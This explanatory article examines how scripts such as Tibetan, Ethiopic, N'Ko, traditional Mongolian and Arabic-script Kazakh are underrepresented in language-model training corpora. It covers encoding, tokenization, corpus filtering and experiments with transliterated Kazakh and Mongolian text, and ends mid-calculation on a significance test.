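# Underrepresented writing systems in language-model training data and what they mean for minority-language speakers

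## What is a writing system to a language model, and whose scripts are at stake?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people have written, most of it from the web. Nearly all of that text is in a few scripts, mainly Latin. Very little is in Tibetan, the Ethiopic script used for Amharic, N'Ko (a West African alphabet) or the traditional vertical script of Mongolian. A script is underrepresented when training data contains far less text in it than the number of people who write in it would suggest. Because of this shortage, those people can pay more for the same text, and the model can make more mistakes and have less information about their own books and places. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the script itself, the language or the small amount of text. The answer matters in practice because converting text from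 one alphabet to another costs much less than producing new text.

### Language, script and writing system

A script is a set of written characters, such as Cyrillic, and can serve many languages, including Kazakh. A writing system is a script together with the rules a particular language follows when using it, especially spelling. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, which share the Latin alphabet but spell even the word for "I" differently (*jeg* and *eg*). In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a speech recogniser trained on Bokmål on two sets of recordings. It substituted a wrong word about 10 times per 100 words on the mostly Bokmål set and 35 times on the mostly Nynorsk set. Most of the substitutions on the Nynorsk set were the right word in Bokmål spelling.

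In *Writing System and Speaker Metadata for 2,800+ Language Varieties*, van Esch, Lucassen and colleagues at Google (2022) matched 2,831 living language varieties to the scripts in which people write them, and found 112 scripts in use. Latin is the only script of 2,316 languages, while Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Arabic and Cyrillic are each used for around 100. Another 58 scripts are used for only one language, so all the text in them has to come from that language's writers. The census counts speakers of a language, not how many of them write in each script. Javanese, for example, has its own script but is far more often written in Latin letters. Van Esch and colleagues could find no reliable source for how many speakers of a language are comfortable using each of its scripts, so any claim that a script has less text than expected for its number of writers relies on a rough estimate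 of that number.

A script can be scarce online because its language has no other. Tibetan and Amharic are like this. Where text in the script is missing, the whole language is missing, and a list of supported languages will show the hole. Kazakh, Mongolian and Punjabi are different. They are cases of digraphia, the use of two or more scripts for one language, and in each of them a dominant script hides another. A developer can truthfully list Kazakh as supported on the strength of Cyrillic text, while a Kazakh in China who learned to read in Arabic letters gets little from it. (Linguists also apply the term to Japanese, which mixes several scripts within a sentence. There every reader learns the whole mixture, so no group loses its script.)

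For this reason, carefully built corpora (large collections of text) have a separate entry for each language-script pair. Kazakh in Cyrillic and Kazakh in Arabic script, for example, are separate entries, each with a standard four-letter script code. Many datasets omit the code. Lau and colleagues found none in the labels of Common Voice and FLEURS, two widely used speech collections, so users have to assume which script they are getting.

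### Why communities write differently

Several of these scripts have close ties to religion. Tibetan writing spread with the translation of Buddhist scripture, and Ethiopic was first used to write Ge'ez, still the liturgical language of the Ethiopian Orthodox church. In Senegal, Wolof, Pulaar, Mandinka and Soninke have official Latin spellings, but they are also written in Ajami, an Arabic-based alphabet familiar to people who went to Quranic schools, many of whom cannot read French. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) describes a divide between the two scripts, with Ajami used mainly for religion and traditional medicine and Latin letters used in the digital world.

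The script used to write Punjabi depends on the country. Writers in India use Gurmukhi, the script of the Sikh scriptures. In Pakistan, where most speakers live, they use Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script.

Kazakh is also written in different scripts on either side of a border, but in this case the cause was state reform. The Turkic peoples of the Soviet Union replaced Arabic script with Latin after a congress in Baku in 1926, and about a decade later the Soviet authorities imposed Cyrillic by decree, according to AsiaNews' *The Eternal Alphabet Dispute in Central Asia*. Kazakhs in China write in an Arabic-based alphabet today. Kazakhstan has been planning a return to Latin, and some of the technical literature, including Lau and colleagues, gives 2025 as the date, but that year passed without a switch and Cyrillic remains the working script. In September 2026 an official of the Ministry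 of Science and Higher Education said that work on the alphabet and its spelling rules was continuing and that only a government directive could set a deadline, according to hronika.kz's *Kazakhstan Yet to Set Timeline for Transition to Latin Script* (2026).

Reforms of this kind can easily add a script without removing the old one. Uzbekistan began to move from Cyrillic to Latin in 1993 and planned to finish by 2000. Both scripts are still in wide use, and in July 2026 the lower house of parliament approved another version of the Latin alphabet, as The Times of Central Asia's *Language Policy* page records. Kazakhstan's reform has not started, but Smirnov, who studied the country's Latinisation policy, describes a set of rival Latin alphabets already in circulation. A program that works on characters handles each alphabet as a different spelling.

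Mongolia replaced its traditional script, Mongol bichig, with Cyrillic in the 1940s under Soviet influence, while Mongols in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia kept the traditional script. News.MN's *Restoring traditional Mongolian script* reports that three million people use Cyrillic and nearly six million use Mongol bichig. These are rough press figures, and the larger one probably includes many people who seldom write the script.

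Article 7.1 of Mongolia's 2015 language law keeps Cyrillic for official business, although press reports often describe the country as replacing it with the traditional script, bichig. Article 7.2, in force since 1 January 2025, adds bichig alongside Cyrillic for state and local government bodies, "step by step" and subject to adequate preparation; it does not mention companies. Eurasian Research reports that the government aims to restore bichig fully by 2030. That looks hard to achieve. The law requires schools to teach bichig from the sixth grade, yet Mongolians under 30 generally do not understand it, according to The Diplomat's *The Complex Geopolitics of Mongolia's Language Reform* (2024). Cyrillic is the script most people in Mongolia can read.

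The Guinean writer Solomana Kanté devised the N'Ko script in 1949 for the Manding languages of West Africa, including Mandinka. Two schoolboys in Guinea, the brothers Ibrahima and Abdoulaye Barry, devised the Adlam script around 1989 for Fula, known in Senegal as Pulaar. Fula speakers now have three scripts: Latin, Ajami and Adlam.

### From a written word to a prediction

A Kazakh in Almaty writes the word for "child" as бала, a Kazakh in Xinjiang writes it as بالا, and in Latin letters it is *bala*. Someone who knows all three scripts recognizes these as the same word. A language model working on text receives only numbers that stand for the letters, not their shapes.

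The first of these numbers comes from Unicode, the international standard for digital text, which assigns each character its own number, called a code point. Cyrillic б is number 1,073, Arabic ب is 1,576 and Latin b is 98. Unicode assigns these numbers by script rather than sound, so they don't reflect that all three letters stand for the same sound. Even Cyrillic а and Latin a, which look the same in most typefaces, have different numbers (1,072 and 97).

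Computers store these numbers as bytes, units with 256 possible values. UTF-8, the format of nearly all web pages, uses one byte for code points up to 127, two for those up to 2,047, three for those up to 65,535 and four for the rest. The letter б is stored as the bytes 208 and 177. The words бала and بالا take eight bytes each, while *bala* takes four.

| Script | Example | Bytes per character |
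|---|---|---|
| Latin, unaccented letters | English | 1 |
| Cyrillic | Kazakh in Kazakhstan, Mongolian in Mongolia | 2 |
| Arabic | Kazakh in China, Punjabi in Pakistan | 2 |
| N'Ko | Manding languages | 2 |
| Devanagari | Hindi | 3 |
| Gurmukhi | Punjabi in India | 3 |
| Tibetan | Tibetan | 3 |
| Ethiopic | Amharic | 3 |
| Traditional Mongolian | Mongolian in Inner Mongolia | 3 |
| Adlam | Fula | 4 |

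A script's place in this table depends on where Unicode's editors had space for it. N'Ko occupies numbers 1,984 to 2,047, the last that fit into two bytes. Adlam starts at 125,184, where each character takes four. Bytes per character are also a poor guide to bytes per word, because some scripts fit more of a word into each character. An Ethiopic character usually stands for a whole syllable, so the Amharic greeting ሰላም (*selam*) needs three characters and nine bytes, against five bytes in Latin letters. That is less than twice as many bytes, while the table alone would suggest three times as many.

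Next, the tokenizer cuts the bytes into tokens, the units in which a model takes in and produces text. It keeps common strings as single tokens and splits rare ones into fragments, sometimes into single bytes. Each token comes from a fixed list, and the model stores a long row of learned values for each one. It uses the values of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The spellings бала and بالا get similar values only if the training text uses them in similar contexts or otherwise links the two scripts. When one of the spellings rarely appears, the model has little from which to learn the connection.

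Pre-training is the stage at which a model learns these probabilities from a very large body of text, called the pre-training corpus. If the corpus contains "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", for instance, training adjusts the model's values to make "Ulaanbaatar" more probable after "The capital of Mongolia is". Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. For a text of N tokens the general formula is:

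perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so comparing it between scripts can be misleading. Suppose a tokenizer has no entries for Cyrillic words and falls back on single bytes. Nearly every letter in Russian text then begins with byte 208 or 209, which is easy to predict, so perplexity falls without the model understanding the text any better. Two scripts may have different perplexities only because the tokenizer split one more finely than the other.

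### What a script needs before anyone can type it

None of this can start until the script has code points and people can type them. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues set out the basic requirements in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a Stanford white paper of February 2026. Unicode must encode the script, and somebody must draw legible fonts for it and design a keyboard or another method of input. Software makers also need locale data, meaning the language's conventions for dates, numbers and plurals, before they can translate a menu properly. To display text correctly, software must also join Arabic letters, stack Tibetan consonants and run Mongolian down the page, so fonts alone are not enough.

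According to the white paper, more than 6,000 of the world's 7,000-odd languages are "digitally disadvantaged", meaning that mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications do not support them. The paper also gives a finer breakdown of 7,829 languages, of which 3,996 show no sign of digital support and 33 have every level of support up to virtual assistants. The figure of 6,000 is not a count of missing scripts, because many of these languages are unwritten and a great many others use Latin letters that any phone can display but lack tools such as spell-checkers and translation.

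The number of scripts that Unicode still lacks is smaller and less certain. Version 15.0, from 2022, covered 161 scripts, more than the 112 that van Esch and colleagues found in use, because it includes historical scripts that scholars need, such as Egyptian hieroglyphs and cuneiform. Later versions have added others. Specialists who prepare proposals for new scripts have estimated that over a hundred remain, many of them historical and some recently invented with few users. An exact count is impossible because there is no agreement on what counts as a separate script. All the scripts in the table above have code points, though some took a long time to get them. N'Ko was added in 2006, and Adlam in 2016, more than 25 years after the Barry brothers created it.

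A script can have Unicode code points and still be hard to use digitally. Mongolian has sizable collections of text for language research, yet Pava and colleagues class it as digitally disadvantaged because the encoding of its script remains incomplete or inconsistent. *The Digitisation Odyssey of the Mongolian Script in Unicode* calls the traditional script one of the few living scripts that nobody can search digitally, and points to the lack of a universal standard for joining its letters. Part of the difficulty is that Unicode encodes the script by sound rather than by shape. The letters for *o* and *u* have separate code points although they look alike in most positions. Two people can therefore type words that look identical on the screen but are stored as different code points, and a search for one misses the other. A tokenizer will also treat them as different words.

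Welsh is nearly the reverse case, with modest amounts of text but good tools, thanks to government money. More often, the shortages of text and tools make each other worse. People without a keyboard for their script produce little text, which leaves developers with little material for building the next tool. Bilingual speakers who cannot type their own script tend to switch to a language or alphabet that their phone supports, which adds to the text available in the dominant script.

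## How do some scripts come to be nearly absent from training data?

People who cannot type their script leave little text to collect, but that explains only part of the shortage. News sites publish in traditional Mongolian and in Arabic-script Kazakh, yet the main corpora of a few years ago contained no text labeled as either. A web page goes through several automatic steps before it becomes training data, and text in less widely used scripts can be lost at each one.

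### What recent corpora contain

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of billions of web pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) turned 96 of its crawls, from 2013 to April 2024, into 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 language-script pairs, excluding English, which has a separate companion corpus. Russian, Mandarin Chinese, German, Japanese, Spanish and French make up 13.7 terabytes, or 68% of the total. Only 203 pairs have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 70% of the pairs, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, so the number of pairs greatly overstates how many languages have a usable variety of text.

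The 80 largest language-script pairs use 24 scripts, and all but Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari appear with only one language. Amharic, with 2.49 gigabytes (GB), supplies all the Ethiopic text in this group. The Tibetan, N'Ko, Adlam and traditional Mongolian scripts have too little text to be included. Kazakh and Mongolian appear only in Cyrillic, with 20.67 GB and 8.52 GB. Uzbek appears in both Cyrillic and Latin. Its Cyrillic text has more bytes (6.12 GB against 4.45 GB) but fewer words (545 million against 687 million), because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes.

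*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a European research project's corpus of 30 trillion tokens in close to 200 language-script pairs. English makes up 55% of the corpus. In as many as 25 of the smaller languages, especially African ones, most documents come from biblical sites.

*DCAD-2000* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a corpus that merges FineWeb2 with other collections and newer crawls, has the widest list of scripts. It lists 2,282 languages and 159 scripts, nearly every script in Unicode. Text in Latin, Cyrillic, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic characters makes up 93% of its 8.63 billion documents. Much of what it lists under rare scripts cannot be real text. It lists 80 GB in Bamum, a script from Cameroon with very few users, compared with 64 GB in Cyrillic Kazakh. It also lists 14 GB of cuneiform and 7 GB of Linear A, an undeciphered script from Bronze Age Crete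 that survives only in short inscriptions. These files probably contain stray symbols and corrupted pages.

The same doubt applies to scripts still in use. DCAD-2000 lists 2.13 GB of N'Ko but only 4.9 million words, or about 430 bytes per word. At a more normal 15 bytes per word, that many words would fill about 75 MB. The corpus also has 1.97 GB of text in traditional Mongolian script, but two-thirds of it has no language label, so a developer who selects text by language would miss the unlabeled text.

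Sharing a script with widely spoken languages does not guarantee coverage. Zhuang, one of China's largest minority languages, uses Latin letters, but *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither DCAD-2000 nor HPLT 3.0 includes it.

### How much text is there per speaker?

Dividing the amount of text by the number of speakers shows how uneven the coverage is. For Amharic in DCAD-2000 the sum is:

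10.27 billion bytes ÷ 35 million speakers ≈ 290 bytes per speaker

That is about 100 Ethiopic characters at three bytes each, or a couple of sentences. The table shows the same calculation for other languages. Speaker numbers are rounded from censuses and common estimates.

| Language and script | Text in DCAD-2000 (GB) | Speakers (millions) | Bytes per speaker | Characters per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
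| Welsh, Latin | 10.29 | 0.54 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Kazakh, Cyrillic | 64.36 | 14 | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| Punjabi, Gurmukhi | 26.69 | 33 | 810 | 270 |
| Tibetan | 3.37 | 6 | 560 | 190 |
| Uyghur, Arabic | 3.72 | 11 | 340 | 170 |
| Amharic, Ethiopic | 10.27 | 35 | 290 | 100 |
| Punjabi, Shahmukhi | 0.88 | 89 | 10 | 5 |

Welsh and Amharic have almost the same amount of text, although Amharic has about 65 times as many speakers. Punjabi has far less text in Shahmukhi, the script used in Pakistan, than in Gurmukhi, the script used in India, even though Pakistan has more Punjabi speakers. This is partly because many Punjabi speakers in Pakistan read and write mainly in Urdu.

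All these figures are rough. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, which plots speakers against text for each language, warns that some sources count only first-language speakers while others include second-language speakers. The amount of text is uncertain too. DCAD-2000 has three times as much Cyrillic Kazakh as FineWeb2, but it may count some pages more than once because it merges overlapping collections. These errors could easily double or halve a figure in the table, but they are too small to account for the gap between Welsh and Amharic.

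In 2023 some scripts were missing altogether from well-known training corpora. CulturaX, a corpus of 167 languages from that year, had 18 GB of Kazakh in Cyrillic but none labelled as Arabic-script Kazakh, and 12 GB of Mongolian in Cyrillic but none in the traditional script. *MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which compiled these figures, found neither script variety in four other corpora, CC100, mC4, ROOTS and OSCAR.

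### Text that crawlers never collect

Some text exists only on paper or as images. To use Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur exam papers in a test of language models, Li and colleagues had to run the printed pages through optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. Each language needed its own OCR system, and linguists then corrected the output by hand. PDFs pose a similar problem because many are scans, and ordinary web corpora leave PDFs out. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb2, also publishes a corpus made from PDFs, with an OCR quality score in its records.

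Other text is digital but in an outdated encoding. Before Unicode covered their script, typists often used fonts that drew its letters in place of Latin ones. Without the right font, the text appears as meaningless Latin characters. Fonts from Menksoft, an Inner Mongolian firm, instead assigned Mongolian letters to code points that Unicode reserves for private use. Software that follows the standard does not recognise this text as Mongolian, so a corpus builder has to convert it first.

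Crawlers also miss pages because they find new ones mainly by following links. They may never reach a small site that few others link to, and they cannot read messaging apps or anything behind a login. Zhang and colleagues showed how much a more targeted search can find. They compiled lists of good websites in Tibetan, Uyghur, Arabic-script Kazakh and traditional Mongolian by hand, using existing corpora, search engines, web portals and social media, and crawled each site outward from its home page. They used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to write a short program for each site that extracted titles and main text without the menus and footers.

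The MC² corpus also includes text from CulturaX, Wikipedia and a collection of Tibetan news. After duplicates and low-quality pages were removed, it had 2.2 GB of Tibetan, 736 MB of Uyghur, 937 MB of Kazakh and 970 MB of Mongolian. CulturaX had only 718 MB of Tibetan.

MC², a corpus built by a university team, contains nearly 2 GB of text in two script varieties that CulturaX did not list, so the zeros in CulturaX cannot mean that nobody was writing in them. The comparison does not show how much of this text the crawlers missed and how much the later steps discarded. Most of MC² is news, and its method relies on hand-made lists, which are practical for four languages but hardly for a thousand.

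### Pages under the wrong language

After collecting the pages, corpus builders sort them by language. They mostly use simple classifiers based on short sequences of characters, because larger neural networks are too slow for billions of pages. The classifier gives each page a language label and a confidence score.

A language classifier can only assign the labels it has. The classifier used for mC4 has 107 labels, the one used for CulturaX has 176, and GlotLID, which Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2, has 1,880. If a language has no label, its pages are either dropped or labeled as another language. GlotLID has separate labels for different scripts of the same language, and catch-all labels for scripts it does not otherwise support. The catch-all labels explain why DCAD-2000, which was also built with GlotLID, has files supposedly in Linear A.

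Arabic-script Kazakh is a clear case of mislabelling. Zhang and colleagues checked the Uyghur part of CulturaX by going through the 654 websites it came from and assigning a language to each. About 16% of the data turned out to be Kazakh or Arabic. In OSCAR, one of the sources of CulturaX, the share was about a third. The introduction to their paper gives the higher figure for CulturaX, but their table of corpus sizes shows that it belongs to OSCAR:

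- CulturaX: 403 MB labelled Uyghur, 338 MB actually Uyghur, so 65 MB (16%) was wrong.
- OSCAR: 220 MB labelled Uyghur, 146 MB actually Uyghur, so 74 MB (34%) was wrong.

CulturaX contained Arabic-script Kazakh, but it was labelled as Uyghur. Zhang and colleagues recovered 65 MB of Kazakh from CulturaX, which is as much as all the mislabelled text, so hardly any of that text can have been in Arabic. The classifier was probably trained on Kazakh only in Cyrillic, so the closest match it had was Uyghur, a related Turkic language with a similar Arabic-based alphabet. However, 65 MB is only about 7% of the Kazakh in MC², so mislabelling explains a small part of what was missing.

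Language identification errors can fill a small language's dataset with text from a larger one. Suppose a crawl contains a million pages in a large language and a thousand in a small one with the same script. A classifier that labels 99% of pages correctly in each language will put 990 pages of the small language in the right dataset, along with up to 10,000 pages of the large one. If all 10,000 end up there, about 91% of the dataset will be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report that contamination sometimes exceeds 90% for small languages with a large close relative.

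To reduce the number of pages assigned to the wrong language, researchers listed words that are common in each language and rare in others. In about a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words. The researchers removed those documents unless the web address suggested that the page was in the right language. In a manual check of three languages, the share of pages in the right language rose by almost 30% in some of them.

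A distinctive script makes a language easier to identify, since no large language can be mistaken for Tibetan. The worst errors that Oepen and colleagues found when they inspected HPLT 3.0 by hand were between close relatives in familiar scripts. Between 66% and 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, and 19% to 31% of those labelled Asturian were in another language, often Spanish. The error rate was below 5% for most of the 23 languages they inspected, but those 23 did not include Tibetan, Amharic or Uyghur.

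Corpus builders also discard pages on which the classifier's confidence is low. The builders of mC4 required 70% confidence in every language. Penedo and colleagues found that the best threshold varies widely, from above 80% for Russian and Arabic to about 30% for Swahili. Even at 30%, almost two-thirds of the pages labelled Swahili dropped out. They therefore set the threshold for each language from its own scores:

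threshold = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

For example, if a language's confidence scores have a median of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. The mC4 rule would discard a large share of that language's pages because the classifier is less sure of the language.

### Checking the script instead of the language

A text's script is easier to identify than its language, because each character's code point identifies its script or marks it as shared. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2023) used this in *GlotScript* to check existing corpora. They first compiled a list of the scripts used for more than 7,000 languages from several reference sources, including the census by van Esch and colleagues. A script counts as a main script for a language if at least two of three sources list it, or if only one source has any information on the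 language. A script that only one of several sources lists is classed as secondary.

Their program then looks up each character in a sentence and finds the script most of them belong to. If that is not a main script for the labeled language, the program counts the sentence as an error. A sentence in Greek letters labeled "Welsh" must be an error, and the program can detect it without any other information about either language.

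Kargaran and colleagues tested 1,000 random sentences for each of 107 languages in mC4 and 118 in OSCAR. On average 91.7% of the mC4 sentences and 94.7% of the OSCAR sentences were in an expected script. The averages hide some very poor results in mC4:

| Label in mC4 | In an expected script | Main intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 11.6% | Chinese characters, Thai |
| Sindhi | 32.9% | Latin |
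| Welsh | 36.7% | Greek |
| Mongolian | 50.2% | Hebrew, Latin |
| Nepali | 60.9% | Chinese characters, Latin |

Not one of the 1,000 Mongolian sentences was in the traditional script. More than a third were in Hebrew letters.

Telugu had the worst result in OSCAR, at 80%, and Amharic had 82%. Most of the wrong sentences in OSCAR were scraps of English, dates and website buttons. Keeping only the longer half of the sentences raised the Amharic figure to 94%. In mC4, the same step made the Welsh and Sindhi results worse, because whole paragraphs were in the wrong language.

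Filtering text by script cannot find Kazakh pages in a Uyghur file, since both languages use the Arabic script. It can also remove good text. Kargaran and colleagues left Latin off their main list of scripts for Persian because most Latin-script text in a Persian file is English, but some people type Persian in Latin letters on their phones. A corpus builder who deletes every mismatch will therefore also delete real text in a language's less common script, making that script even rarer in the training data.

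### Quality filters, duplicates and sampling weights

The next step removes pages that look like spam, menus or gibberish. Typical rules measure word repetition, average word length and the share of lines that end in punctuation. Developers first tuned these rules on English. Tibetan marks the breaks between syllables but not between words, so a program needs a special tool to count Tibetan words. Tibetan sentences end in a vertical stroke and Amharic sentences end in a group of four dots, so a filter that recognises only Latin punctuation would treat good pages in both languages as broken.

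Penedo and colleagues adapted the filtering rules to each language by measuring its Wikipedia, or another reference text if it had none. For languages without their own word-splitting tool, they used one from the closest relative that had one. Another rule requires a text to contain at least two very common words of the language, equivalents of "the" or "and". Some of the automatically generated lists of these words contained a lot of English because the small Wikipedias they came from did, and the team had to correct for this. They chose among methods by training 207 small models on nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Nobody has run the same test for Tibetan or Amharic, so it is uncertain how well the filters suit them.

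Shen and colleagues removed documents that were statistically unusual on eight measures, such as repetition and perplexity, instead of applying fixed rules. If a language has no Wikipedia-trained model, all its documents get the same default perplexity, so perplexity can't identify the unusual ones. The filter removed about 10% of Tibetan documents and 7% of English ones, a modest difference. It removed 21% of N'Ko documents, but much of the N'Ko data looks like noise, so the higher rate may be justified.

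Zhang and colleagues found a different weakness in the Tibetan part of CulturaX. In a sample of 100 pages, 42 still contained headers or footers. Such text makes a corpus larger but gives a model little to learn from.

Corpus builders then remove near-identical documents. This can shrink a small language's corpus considerably, since minority-language sites often repost each other's articles, but most of the text removed is repetition. When Oepen and colleagues began removing duplicates across all their crawls together, the average share of unique passages rose from 52% to 73%, with generally larger gains in small and medium-sized languages. For English, Russian and Chinese, they removed duplicates only within each crawl, to save computing time. The three largest languages therefore keep more repeated text, and the published sizes overstate their lead.

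Finally, the developer of a model decides how often to draw on each language during training. One option is to use the natural proportions of the corpus. Another is temperature sampling, which gives small languages a larger share. If n is the amount of text in a language, its share of the training data is:

share = n^(1/τ) ÷ the sum of n^(1/τ) over all languages

With τ = 1 the proportions stay as they are, and a higher τ makes them more equal. FineWeb2 has about 2,300 times as much Russian as Amharic. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) uses τ = 3.3 in some experiments. At that value, a model trains on only about 10 times as much Russian as Amharic, but in a long training run this requires repeating the same Amharic pages many times.

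Developers might leave small languages out for fear of making a model worse at English. Foroutan and colleagues tested this by training three-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, while increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400. The error in predicting English text did not change when the other languages kept their natural proportions, and it rose by about 1% with temperature sampling, which gives smaller languages a larger share. At this scale, then, adding hundreds of small languages does English little harm, but natural proportions leave those languages with very little text. Amharic, for example, is about 0.01% of FineWeb2, which would come to roughly 7 million of the 60 billion non-English tokens.

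### What commercial models learn from

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the language mix of their training data, and most companies that release a model's weights do not release its training text. These unpublished corpora may contain more Tibetan or Amharic than the open ones, from licensed books, scanned documents or machine translation, or less if the company filters more strictly or samples mainly from large languages.

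Only the companies know how much text in each script they used to train their models. A model's list of tokens gives a hint, because developers build it from a sample of text. Kargaran and colleagues found tokens from 18 scripts in the list for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. But a model can also process a script byte by byte, so a script with no tokens of its own may still have been in the training data. Test scores are not conclusive either, since a model can do badly in a language despite training on a fair amount of it, or do well because it was trained on a related one.

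## What is lost when text from a dominant script stands in for another's?

A developer who lacks text in one script can transliterate text from another, changing the letters but keeping the words. FineWeb2 has about 22 times as much Kazakh in Cyrillic as MC² has in Arabic script, and a simple program can convert one alphabet to the other, so transliteration looks like an easy way to end the shortage of Arabic-script Kazakh.

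Zhang and colleagues, who built MC², give two reasons to doubt that text converted from another script is an adequate substitute. For some languages, including Mongolian, conversion introduces too many mistakes for the text to be good training material. Kazakh can be converted reliably, but text from Kazakhstan describes life in Kazakhstan, while the people who read Kazakh in Arabic letters mostly live in China.

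### Why the source of the text matters

The point about Kazakhstan rests on a more general argument:

1. Communities that write one language in different scripts often live in different countries, with their own schools, laws and media.
2. They therefore write about different places, institutions and events.
3. Transliteration changes the letters of a text and leaves its subject matter alone.
4. A model that trains only on transliterated text therefore learns about the people who wrote the original, and little about the people who use the script.

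Step 3 is true by definition. Step 1 fits Kazakh, Mongolian and Punjabi, but not Serbian, because most people in Serbia read both Cyrillic and Latin. Converting Serbian text from one alphabet to the other should therefore lose little.

Two scripts for the same language most often carry different material because a border separates their writers, but it can also happen within one country. In Senegal, Wolof is written in both Latin script and Ajami, and writers use Ajami mainly for religion and traditional medicine. A collection of Latin-script Wolof converted to Ajami would therefore have little on either subject.

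Step 2 needs evidence, and so does the assumption that the differences are large enough to change a model's answers. *CINO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented a model for minority languages in China and left open how well a model trained on one country's text would handle another's, and how much the writing system would matter. Zhang and colleagues then ran two experiments, one on Mongolian and one on Kazakh.

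### Training on converted Mongolian

Both experiments used XLM-RoBERTa-large, which Facebook researchers released in 2019. It has 560 million parameters (adjustable values), far fewer than a modern chatbot, and learns by guessing hidden words in a text. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy on 900 MB of text from MC² that was originally written in the traditional Mongolian script. They trained another on the same amount of Cyrillic Mongolian text from CulturaX, after converting it to the traditional script.

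Training loss, which measures a model's errors on the text it is learning from, stayed much higher for the converted text. This suggests that the text was full of errors with no pattern to learn. Zhang and colleagues also tested both copies on native Mongolian text held out of training. Perplexity fell steadily for the copy trained on native text but rose sharply for the copy trained on converted text, so training on converted text made the model worse at predicting real Mongolian.

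Mongolian is hard to convert from Cyrillic to the traditional script because the two spellings follow different principles. Cyrillic spelling is close to modern speech, while the traditional script preserves an older pronunciation. The word for "mountain" is уул (*uul*) in Cyrillic but *agula* in the traditional script. The Cyrillic form doesn't show where the *g* and the final *a* belong, so converting it requires knowing the word's traditional spelling. Sometimes the right spelling also depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, Cyrillic асар can mean "pavilion" or "very", which the traditional script spells differently, as *asar* and *asuru*.

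Zhang and colleagues used the only open-source converter then available. It was trained on 80,000 sentence pairs produced by another, closed-source converter, so it probably reproduced some of that program's mistakes as well as making its own. Its output got worse as the input got longer, so the researchers split every document into sentences, but long sentences still converted badly. One, a news item about the Swedish Academy giving up its attempts to reach Bob Dylan about the 2016 Nobel Prize, ended in a string of similar words after conversion.

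Results from one faulty converter do not establish that converting Mongolian always harms a model. The test also favored the native text for reasons unrelated to spelling. The test passages came from the same corpus as the native training text, so they shared its subjects and probably many of its websites, while the converted text came from a different collection, written mostly in Mongolia. Even a perfect converter would probably have left a gap between the two models, and the experiment cannot separate that gap from the damage done by the converter.

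A fairer test would use text from Mongolia written in the traditional script. More such text should become available as state bodies there begin to use the script alongside Cyrillic.

A model can learn a tool's mistakes from machine-translated text as well as from transliterated text. For *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten specialists who work on Serbian. One said that Serbia's state-funded AI institute had trained a model on material machine-translated into Serbian, and that the model produced made-up words such as *аффекција*. This is the English word "affection" in Cyrillic letters with a Serbian ending.

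### Two Kazakh models and 25 questions

Kazakh has fixed rules for converting between Cyrillic and Arabic script, and Zhang and colleagues consider the conversion perfect. They could therefore test whether the text itself differs, without accounting for conversion errors. They trained one copy of XLM-RoBERTa-large on 900 MB of Cyrillic Kazakh from CulturaX and another on 900 MB of Arabic-script Kazakh from MC².

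They then gave both models 25 unfinished sentences, each in the script that the model had trained on. Every sentence had two possible endings, one that suited Kazakhs in China and one that suited Kazakhstan. The researchers wrote them by comparing Wikipedia articles about the two communities, and covered geography, politics and daily life. The ending with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. They published the perplexities for three of the sentences:

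| Sentence | Ending | Arabic-script model | Cyrillic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The currency used here is … | Renminbi (China) | 1.97 | 7.29 |
| | Tenge (Kazakhstan) | 3.33 | 6.55 |
| On May 1st we celebrate … | International Workers' Day (China) | 2.48 | 5.46 |
| | People's Unity Day (Kazakhstan) | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| There is a big lake near my home called … | Sayram Lake (China) | 3.33 | 3.15 |
| | Lake Balkhash (Kazakhstan) | 4.35 | 2.66 |

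Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the tokenizer may split the two scripts differently. On the currency question, "renminbi" was much more predictable than "tenge" for the Arabic-script model, while "tenge" was slightly more predictable for the Cyrillic model.

Either ending can be correct, depending on who "we" are and where "here" is, so the test measures which country's answer a model gives by default. A model could have learned about both currencies and still give a Kazakh speaker the wrong one.

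In these three examples each model chose the ending that suited its own script's community. The full results are less neat. The Arabic-script model chose the Chinese ending for 21 of the 25 sentences (84%), while the Cyrillic model chose the Kazakhstani ending for 14 (56%). Zhang and colleagues interpret both figures as signs of cultural alignment, but only the first differs clearly from chance. If a model picked endings by tossing a coin, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 would be:

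p = 2 × (12,650 + 2,300 + 300 + 25 + 1) ÷ 2²⁵ ≈ 0.001

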